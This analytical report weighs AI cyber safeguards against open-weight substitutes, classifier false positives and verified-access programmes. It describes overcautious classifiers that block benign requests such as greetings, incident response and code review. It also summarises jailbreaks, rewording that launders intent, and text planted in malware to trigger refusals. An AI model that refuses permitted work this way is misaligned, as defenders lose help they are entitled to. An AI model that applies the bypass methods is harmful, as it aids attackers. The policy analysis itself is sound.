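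Researchers could get the first number from a modest experiment. They could give several commercial models three versions of each malware file, one with no planted text, one with planted text about weapons, and one with a planted false claim that the file is harmless, and record refusals separately from clean verdicts. To estimate a refusal rate near 5% to within two percentage points, they would need about 456 different files for each version. The companies that run the models could learn much of this from their own records. Anthropic, for example, could count how often its weapons classifiers stop requests to examine computer code.

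## Whether restrictions stop attackers who can switch models

When a company's model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may get the same help from another model. How much the refusal protects anyone then depends on how much worse the other model is. *Marginal risk* is the harm a model adds beyond what an attacker could do with the other tools available. For a single attack, it equals

(P₁ − P₂) × H,

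where P₁ is the chance that the attack succeeds with the model's full help, P₂ is the chance with the attacker's best substitute, and H is the harm a successful attack would do. If the attacker switches after a refusal, the refusal can't prevent more expected harm than this.

A substitute model may be less capable than the restricted one, take longer to set up, cost more, or make the attacker easier to catch. If it has none of these drawbacks, restrictions don't hinder an attacker who switches, even if the restricted model refuses every harmful request.

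Marginal risk can be a misleading measure when several companies use it. If two companies offer equally good models without restrictions, each can truthfully claim that its own model adds no marginal risk, because an attacker could use the other one. Yet attackers would lose a great deal if both companies restricted their models. Even a joint restriction stops working once an equally good open-weight model is available, because nobody can recall the copies.

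### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models, whose parameters are private. AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest requiring more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

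AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

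Other estimates are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but overall comparable only to the older GPT-5.2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May that since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months. On its index of general ability, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

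Z.ai launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry used a version of Epoch's index for cyber ability to estimate the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a shorter lag, estimated by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI.

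| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
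| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cyber tests suggest that it is, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag for 2026 is slightly longer than the three months or so it estimated in October 2025. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so they don't show how easily someone who was refused help with a pathogen could find another model that would help.

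### What a few months are worth in ability

A lag of a few months can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how much the leading models improved in that time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI said it could not predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

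*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome. The strongest US models, tested with their safeguards turned off, did so for 20 of the flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. An attacker who had to use Kimi K3 instead of one of those models would have lost a great deal of capability.

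However, averages may understate what a patient attacker can do. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes seven attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders, but AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

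GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, and Mythos in 14%. An attacker would therefore need, on average, about 8.3 attempts per working exploit with GLM-5.3 and 7.1 with Mythos. Withholding Mythos does very little to stop an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 from building exploits.

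The gap is wider for complete attacks. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. Tom Uren's view that open-weight models have made the debate over Mythos moot is therefore more accurate for writing exploits than for carrying out a complete attack, and more accurate for Mythos than for the newest restricted models.

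Attackers who switch to these models will meet few obstacles. AISI notes that people with an open-weight model's parameters can often easily reverse its refusal training. Attackers may not need to do this, since Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks it tested, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains from this comparison, but the independent tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also suggest that attackers will meet few obstacles.

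### Cost and the risk of getting caught

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on average and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are estimates because AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models.

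These prices are for renting a model on somebody else's computers. A person who wants complete privacy has to run the model on their own hardware, which is expensive for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year. So a hacker with a good gaming computer may be a year behind the best models, while one who can afford a server is only a few months behind.

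Renting a hosted model is easier than running one privately, but it leaves records. The hosting company can see the requests and may know who paid for them, though it may never look. An attacker who runs the model privately leaves no such records. If a refusal had led the GTG-1002 spies to switch to a privately run model almost as good as Claude, they might have become much harder to detect while losing a little ability. The refusal could then have made the campaign more likely to succeed.

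### What defenders can do with the delay

A temporary restriction is useful if defenders repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic offers its release of Mythos Preview as an example. It gave the model only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 became available about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also held back the model's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

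Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until users install a fix. Suppose a defender finds a flaw in the first week of a five-month delay, the software's maker takes two months to release a fix, and a hospital installs it a month later. The hospital is protected against that flaw almost two months before attackers get a comparable open-weight model. A hospital that installs updates only twice a year could still be exposed when the model arrives. The figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities does not measure how many users are in each position.

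The head start can even harm a hospital that is slow to install updates, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, turning a fix into an exploit used to depend mostly on scarce experts who could reverse-engineer software. Its researchers gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without the source code. The model built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model demonstrated its first flaw within 31 minutes and that the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours.

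Those results came from a restricted model, but an open-weight model can now do similar work. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have to click once. Even a user who installs every update on the first day is exposed to this kind of attack. To counter it, Firefox's makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. More time to search for old flaws wouldn't help.

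Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. It does not say that AI wrote either exploit. According to Axios, most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. Companies often have good reasons to wait, since they need to test whether an update will crash their systems, and many updates require them to shut something down.

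The delay also doesn't prevent crimes for which an older model is good enough. If last year's model can write a convincing fraudulent email, a refusal by the newest model protects hardly anyone. A developer can use the delay to justify restrictions only on tasks that the newest models do clearly better.

### Which models attackers choose

In published cases, attackers often use commercial models. The GTG-1002 spies and the Iranian operator who built surveillance malware both used Claude and worked around its refusals. Their choice is weak evidence that open-weight models are less convenient than their critics fear.

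Others used someone else's account, like the French-speaking hacktivist with the stolen API keys. The unauthorised charges after the OpenCode break-in suggest that somebody was using or reselling stolen access there too. Stolen access costs the thief nothing, which removes the price advantage of open-weight models. It also leaves the key's owner with the legal and financial trouble.

The clearest evidence of switching is the covert platform for life scientists, which automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. With this kind of software, the user keeps the best model for most of the work and needs the substitute only for the refused steps, so "switching" is a poor description. A refusal then reduces the quality of only those steps. Whether that matters depends on how hard they are, and they may well be among the hardest.

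These cases can't show how common it is for attackers to use commercial accounts, stolen or resold access, criminal services or private models, because most of them come from the companies whose models the attackers used. Anthropic can count the accounts it bans, but not the criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. It also can't tell whether a banned customer was using another model at the same time.

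Investigators could learn some of this from the attacks. Malware that gets instructions from a model while it runs has to contain the model or a way to reach it, and an analyst can find either. Code that an attacker wrote earlier with a model's help usually contains no such trace. Malware samples will therefore provide better evidence about programs that depend on AI while they run than about programs written with AI, which are probably more numerous.

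### Researchers who leave

Refusals may also drive away legitimate researchers. After Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, CNA reported fears that refusals would send customers to Chinese companies. Olejnik, quoted by CNA, expects the asymmetry between attackers and defenders to grow as open-weight models improve.

Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, relays statements supporting this account from people who look for security flaws professionally. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said that a model stops working as soon as it recognises a security task, which makes it almost useless for a full search for flaws. Chris Anley, chief scientist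 at the security company NCC Group, said that researchers can't simply avoid the forbidden step of exploiting a suspected flaw, because they can hardly confirm that the flaw is dangerous until they try.

Other researchers chose their models for different reasons. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, said that his colleagues use the leading commercial models mainly to reverse-engineer programs. They prefer to find flaws and build exploits with models on their own computers, so the material never leaves the company. Antipov notes that an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that a leak could let criminals attack before a fix exists. Crowdfense would have good reason to work this way even if commercial models never refused.

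Other researchers told Antipov's sources that the filters are no serious obstacle because they use AI only for preparation. They have a model explain unfamiliar code or write a small tool, then look for the flaw themselves. Restrictions therefore displace some researchers, but a few statements can't show how many, especially since the people most annoyed by refusals are also the most likely to talk to a journalist about them.

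Usage figures also don't show whether refusals make people switch models. According to CNA, GLM-5.2 rose quickly in the usage charts of OpenRouter, a platform where developers can choose among many companies' models. But it costs less than its American competitors and nearly matches them at programming, so it would probably have become popular even if they never refused a request. To find out why people switch, someone would need to survey researchers about which tasks they moved to another model and whether they did so because of a refusal, the price or confidentiality.

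Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can find flaws for defenders too, so a researcher who switches to it after a refusal can still protect people. The loss to security is the difference in ability between the model the researcher wanted and the one they ended up with, plus the time spent switching. If GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos at building exploits, a refusal does little to limit what well-equipped researchers or attackers can do. Critics who say that open-weight models make restrictions useless against attackers must therefore accept that the same models reduce the harm to defenders who can run them.

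### Attackers who use what is at hand

Supporters of restrictions can reply that many offenders are opportunists who use the chatbot they already have, and that some give up or go back to older methods when it refuses. A published test comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos indicates what an attacker could do after switching, but not whether a bored teenager or a petty fraudster would bother to switch.

The security benefit of refusals can depend more on how many attackers switch models than on the remaining gap between the models. Suppose an attack succeeds 14% of the time with an unrestricted leading model, 12% with an open-weight substitute and 5% without AI. The first two figures come from Anthropic's exploit tests, and the third is invented. If everyone who meets a refusal switches, the success rate falls only from 14% to 12%. If half of them switch and the rest go on without AI, it falls to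 8.5%, and if nobody switches, it falls to 5%.

The Iranian operator persisted with Claude, which somewhat supports the reply. But the operator still obtained the surveillance program, so the targets were not protected.

Opportunists may also find it easier to switch than this reply assumes. Hosting companies offer GLM-5.2 through an ordinary account, so trying it doesn't require a server. Some criminals don't need to switch at all, because they can buy what someone else made with a model. In 2025, Anthropic described a criminal with basic coding skills who sold finished ransomware to others, who could use it without using a model themselves. If one such seller moves to an open-weight model, all of the customers benefit, including those who would have given up at the first refusal.

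## Whether restrictions can block attackers without blocking defenders

A developer cannot control attackers who switch to an open-weight model, but it can try to make its own restrictions hinder defenders less. Blocking only what attackers ask for is difficult because a filter can use only text, and the wording of a request is a poor indicator of what somebody could do with the answer.

### Alarming words and neutral ones

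System administrators "kill" programs that have frozen, and security teams collect "exploits" to test their repairs. If most of the harmful examples in a filter's training contain such words, the filter may learn to react to the words rather than the intent. It will then stop the administrator and let through a thief who describes the theft in ordinary office language. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that models that refused nearly all openly worded harmful requests answered most of them when they were reworded neutrally. Adding more words to the filter's list blocks more legitimate requests and still misses harmful ones that avoid those words.

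Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the same language model behind each platform's filters, set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,123 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were harmless, such as general-knowledge questions and requests to review ordinary Python code, though some of them contained an alarming word in an innocent context. The other 123 were jailbreaks that had worked in earlier tests.

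| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked before the model read them (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked before the model read them (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 |

Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, so its extra strictness added almost no protection.

Vocabulary doesn't explain all of these errors. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions, which rarely contain a threatening word. Another 25 asked for a code review, the only kind of request that all three platforms wrongly blocked. Unit 42 suspects that the filters mistook certain keywords or formats in the code for an exploit. This error matters most to defenders, who send models a lot of code. Unit 42 finished its tests before 10 March 2025, so the rates are out of date. It is also part of Palo Alto Networks,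 which sells its own protection for AI systems.

### Fable 5's wrong refusals

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 launch statement that it had made the filters on Claude Fable 5 strict so that it could release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That figure includes both correct and wrong blocks, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a filter, a 5% rate for sessions would mean about one request in 390. But some users triggered the filters far more often than others. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account. In one of them he had typed only "hello!", according to Claburn. The greeting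 is very unlikely to have been the cause. Anthropic's classifiers also read stored memory, so an earlier mention of disease might have triggered them, but this is a guess.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* also reports that one user could not get help with a security architect's résumé, and that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several testing organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

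Anthropic attributes such blocks to a "safety margin". Because a classifier makes mistakes, the company sets it to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also protects against small jailbreaks, since a user who gets only slightly past the classifier still can't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's margin as much larger than in any earlier launch.

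When it relaunched the model in July, Anthropic also published the rules that its cyber classifiers are supposed to follow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing or improving malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
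| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow |

Incident response and log analysis are in the benign category, yet Fable refused much of this work when Hugging Face investigated its break-in the same month. The rule already permitted the work, but the classifier failed to recognise it as benign, so a better rule would not have helped Hugging Face.

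In Anthropic's own tests, the strict launch classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks when nobody tried to get around them. An outside partner sent the model single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

### Pressure to block more

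Missing one harmful request can hurt a developer more than thousands of wrong refusals. The US government issued its order of 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

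Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier made the model less helpful to ordinary programmers without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it named the models it tested, so others can check its results.

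At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic has since loosened the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology fallbacks, in which a question goes to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results should now mostly get through, while questions about virology and drug design still go to the weaker model.

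According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. The announcement's summary calls this a 60% drop in false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities, and that part doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders. The system card for Fable 5.1 says that it produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Both published percentages are reductions from an unpublished starting rate, so they can't be converted into a new rate to compare with the original 5%.

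### Judging what the answer would do

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that developers judge requests by their technical content and ignore users' stated purpose. Most of them work at Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3. In their main example, a user asks a model to search a company's cloud storage for files that may hold passwords, copy those files and erase the logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction but complied when the introduction changed, although the actions were identical.

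The framework rates each request on five properties:

- *Offensive action contribution* is how much of the work of an attack the model would do.
- *Offensive risk* is the harm that could follow, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
- *Technical complexity* is the expertise in the answer, from what a layperson knows to what a specialist learns in ten years or more.
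- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve somebody's protection.
- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest people ask for such a thing.

A programmer might give a model some private code and ask it to check for syntax errors, which contributes nothing to an attack. Listing the code's security flaws contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each flaw does the main technical work. If the model is also asked to find vulnerable targets on the internet and attack them, the user has almost nothing left to do.

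Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer raises an attacker's chance of success, since a simple step that anyone could look up adds little. The risk rating measures how much harm a successful attack would do. Benefit and frequency indicate what defenders lose if the model refuses. The developer uses these ratings to write a rule for which requests to allow. The strictest sample rule in the paper allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

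Linder and colleagues show the advantage over existing catalogues with two nearly identical questions about making a program start automatically, one for Windows computers and one for a type of Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK and two other standard schemes put both in the same category. Experts rated the Windows question as less risky, less complex and far more common among honest users, so a developer could reasonably answer it and refuse the other. But the experts rated the defensive benefit of both as negligible, so a model following the strictest sample rule would refuse even the Windows question, which administrators often have good reason to ask.

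If a system ignores the stated purpose of a request, attackers gain nothing by posing as security testers, as the GTG-1002 spies did. Defenders also aren't penalized for saying they have permission, which seems to have counted against the students in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied. The same approach might help against planted text, though Linder and colleagues don't test this. A system that rates the requested action should treat explaining what a file does as low-risk, even if the file contains a paragraph about weapons.

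Their paper relies on expert ratings and worked examples, so it doesn't measure how many wrong refusals the framework would prevent. To use the framework, a developer would first need a program that assigns the ratings automatically. Even the experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required, and they relied largely on their own careers to judge how common it was. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker can split a job into parts that look harmless.

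### Leaving out the dangerous detail

A model can answer the safe part of a request instead of refusing outright. In OpenAI's version, called "safe completions", the model is trained to keep its answer within safe limits rather than to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable. Linder and colleagues suggest that their ratings could also guide such partial answers, which would reduce the risk and still give the user something useful.

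Suppose an administrator asks whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the company's mail server. A language model could explain the cause, list the affected versions and describe the fix, but leave out working attack code. Most administrators need nothing more. Similarly, Fable 5.1 may find vulnerabilities but not build exploits for them.

Defenders who use an exploit to confirm a flaw or test a repair need the part that the model omits. Attackers can also collect partial answers from several conversations or models and fill in the rest. The model should at least state what it has left out, because a defender who mistakes a shortened answer for a complete one may leave a flaw unfixed. Critics saw the same problem in Fable 5's undisclosed restriction on AI development.

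Partial answers could make text planted to trigger a refusal much less effective. If the model declines to discuss the weapons mentioned in a comment but still describes the malicious code below it, the scanner can still flag the code. A separate classifier that stops the whole response would also block that description, however well the model was trained.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Sending blocked requests to another model makes good sense when a substitute is easy to find. If Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, the user loses only the stronger model's extra ability, which is all Anthropic needs to withhold from attackers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked cyber requests currently go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

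The substitute model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Customers who build their own software on Claude, as developers of a scanner normally would, have to set up fallback themselves, because without it a flagged request gets no answer. Users are notified of a switch, but the notice helps only if someone sees it. According to the same article on Fable 5's benchmark problems, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

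Anthropic has published one result that gives an idea of how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness to defenders. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like their predecessors, differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Opus 4.8 completed the cyber tasks that Fable 5.1's filters intercepted, which Anthropic thinks probably lowered Fable 5.1's score. A loss of about five points is modest for a programmer with a mixture of tasks, but it falls entirely on the intercepted tasks, and a malware analyst might have most requests intercepted. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hands requests to a fallback model less often than Fable 5 does, so Opus 5 may sometimes serve that analyst better, although it is nominally the weaker model.

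If an attacker plants text in malware to trigger a refusal, a scanner with fallback set up may still get an answer from another model. But the attacker has still chosen which model examines the malware, and a weaker one may miss it. The scanner should therefore treat a switch between models as it would a refusal.

### Verified access

None of these methods can distinguish a tester from a spy who sends the same words. A verified access programme can, at least in principle, because somebody checks the user's identity before the request arrives. OpenAI offers such access through Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, and Daybreak helped OpenCode resume its investigation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), whose rules are public, has had three levels since October 2026.

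| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

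An individual needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details, describes its security work and confirms that it protects its accounts. Red Team Access requires more. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

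Some work remains forbidden at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. The model should also refuse any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

Anthropic warns approved members that the model may still refuse permitted work, or a classifier may block it, while the company refines its safeguards. Other blocks have administrative causes. On most products, an administrator has to switch on access for the right group of users, and an approved analyst in the wrong group will still face the ordinary filters. On Anthropic's developer platform, a red team that exceeds its user limit loses the special access for everyone until it is back within the limit, so a manager who adds one person too many during an attack could cut off the whole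 team.

The programme also relaxes only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's biology filters, for example, stay in place at every level, so they could still block answers to a verified analyst studying the Hades packages, which contain text about biological weapons. Verification helps defenders whose own work looks dangerous, but it does much less against an attacker who can plant text on some other forbidden subject.

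### Slow checks and excluded defenders

Anthropic aims to approve Defense Access applications in two days, which is quick for an identity check but slow for a company under attack. OpenCode's attackers kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours, so a company that applied when such an attack began might not get approval until the attack was ending. An outside firm that had not applied in advance would wait longer, because Defense Access covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that works for clients needs a further approval, which takes about a week. If Anthropic met both targets, a firm that applied on 1 March, the day a hospital called it in, could start using the less restricted model around 10 March.

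Companies can avoid the delay by applying before they need access, and Anthropic encourages anyone whose security work gets blocked to apply. Those that plan this far ahead probably already have a security team. A small clinic may not know the programme exists, and it would also have to meet the security requirements. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. These precautions are sensible, but organisations with poor security are the least able to adopt them and may be the most likely to need help.

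Foreign defenders face more obstacles. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A firm that protects Ukraine's army from Russian hackers might therefore find it harder to get access than one that protects a chain of shops. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include more.

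Governments can also close such a programme to foreigners without warning. When the order of 12 June arrived, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, so it shut out everybody, including the American defenders the order did not target.

### Accounts worth stealing

An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because it comes with fewer refusals. The theft of API keys from OpenCode shows that attackers already look for this kind of access. Anthropic limits the damage by requiring members who still use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. That is long enough for a serious attack, since Mythos Preview built some of its exploits within hours. The plan to abolish long-lived keys offers better protection, but a thief who takes over an approved employee's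 computer could still use the account.

A thief who takes over a programme member's account would have looser filters and may also have a more compliant model. Members can use Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic found in tests to be somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and accept unverifiable claims of authorisation. Anthropic could still catch the intruder by monitoring, because it knows which organisation owns the account and what work that organisation does, so activity that doesn't fit would stand out more than it would on an anonymous account.

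A patient attacker may be able to meet such a requirement without stealing anything. An intelligence service could easily afford to register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. The GTG-1002 spies, who claimed to work for a security firm, would have had to set one up. The requirement would keep out most criminals and give investigators names and documents to check, but it would not necessarily stop a state.

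## A worked calculation of gains and losses

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm done by its wrong refusals and by the refusals that attackers trigger. The average net benefit per request is

p·r·(1 − s)·H − (1 − p)·f·C − t·q·o·L.

The first product is the gain from stopping attackers. A share p of all requests is malicious, and the model blocks a share r of those. A share s of the blocked attackers get equal help elsewhere, so refusing them prevents nothing. H is the average harm averted by refusing an attacker who doesn't get equal help elsewhere. It is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because most malicious requests would never have led to one.

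The second product is the loss to honest users, who send the remaining share of requests, 1 − p. The model wrongly refuses a share f of those requests, and each wrong refusal loses the user C in time or work.

The third product is the loss from triggered refusals. Attackers make t attempts per request to trigger a refusal, and a share q of the attempts succeed. The system around the model then fails open with probability o, which causes an average loss of L. L accounts for the chance that other checks catch a file the model didn't examine.

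### Why most blocks hit honest users

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is malicious and a filter blocks 95% of these. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious and the filter blocks 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of the legitimate requests, it wrongly blocks about 5,000, so only about 1 in 54 blocked requests is malicious. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it wrongly blocks about 38,000, and only about 1 in 401 blocked requests is malicious.

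The 0.05% and 0.38% are the refusal rates Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's newer and older weapons classifiers. Both rates include justified refusals, but there are too few of those in this example to matter.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) contains a similar calculation for software that detects computer break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop responding to alarms.

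An alarm is useless if everyone ignores it, but a refusal can stop an attacker even if nobody looks into it. A hit rate of 1 in 54 is therefore acceptable if stopping one attacker is worth more than 53 wrong refusals. Leaving triggered refusals aside, a restriction breaks even when

H/C = (1 − p)·f / (p·r·(1 − s)).

If no attacker can get help elsewhere, H must be about 53 times C at the lower false-positive rate and 400 times C at the higher one. If 90% of attackers can get help elsewhere, these ratios rise to about 526 and 4,000.

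Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, proposed a similar test. They multiply a "Value Ratio", which compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use, by a "Targetedness Ratio", which compares how strongly a restriction affects each. In the notation used above, a restriction passes if

[p/(1 − p)] × [r/f] × [(1 − s)·H/C] > 1.

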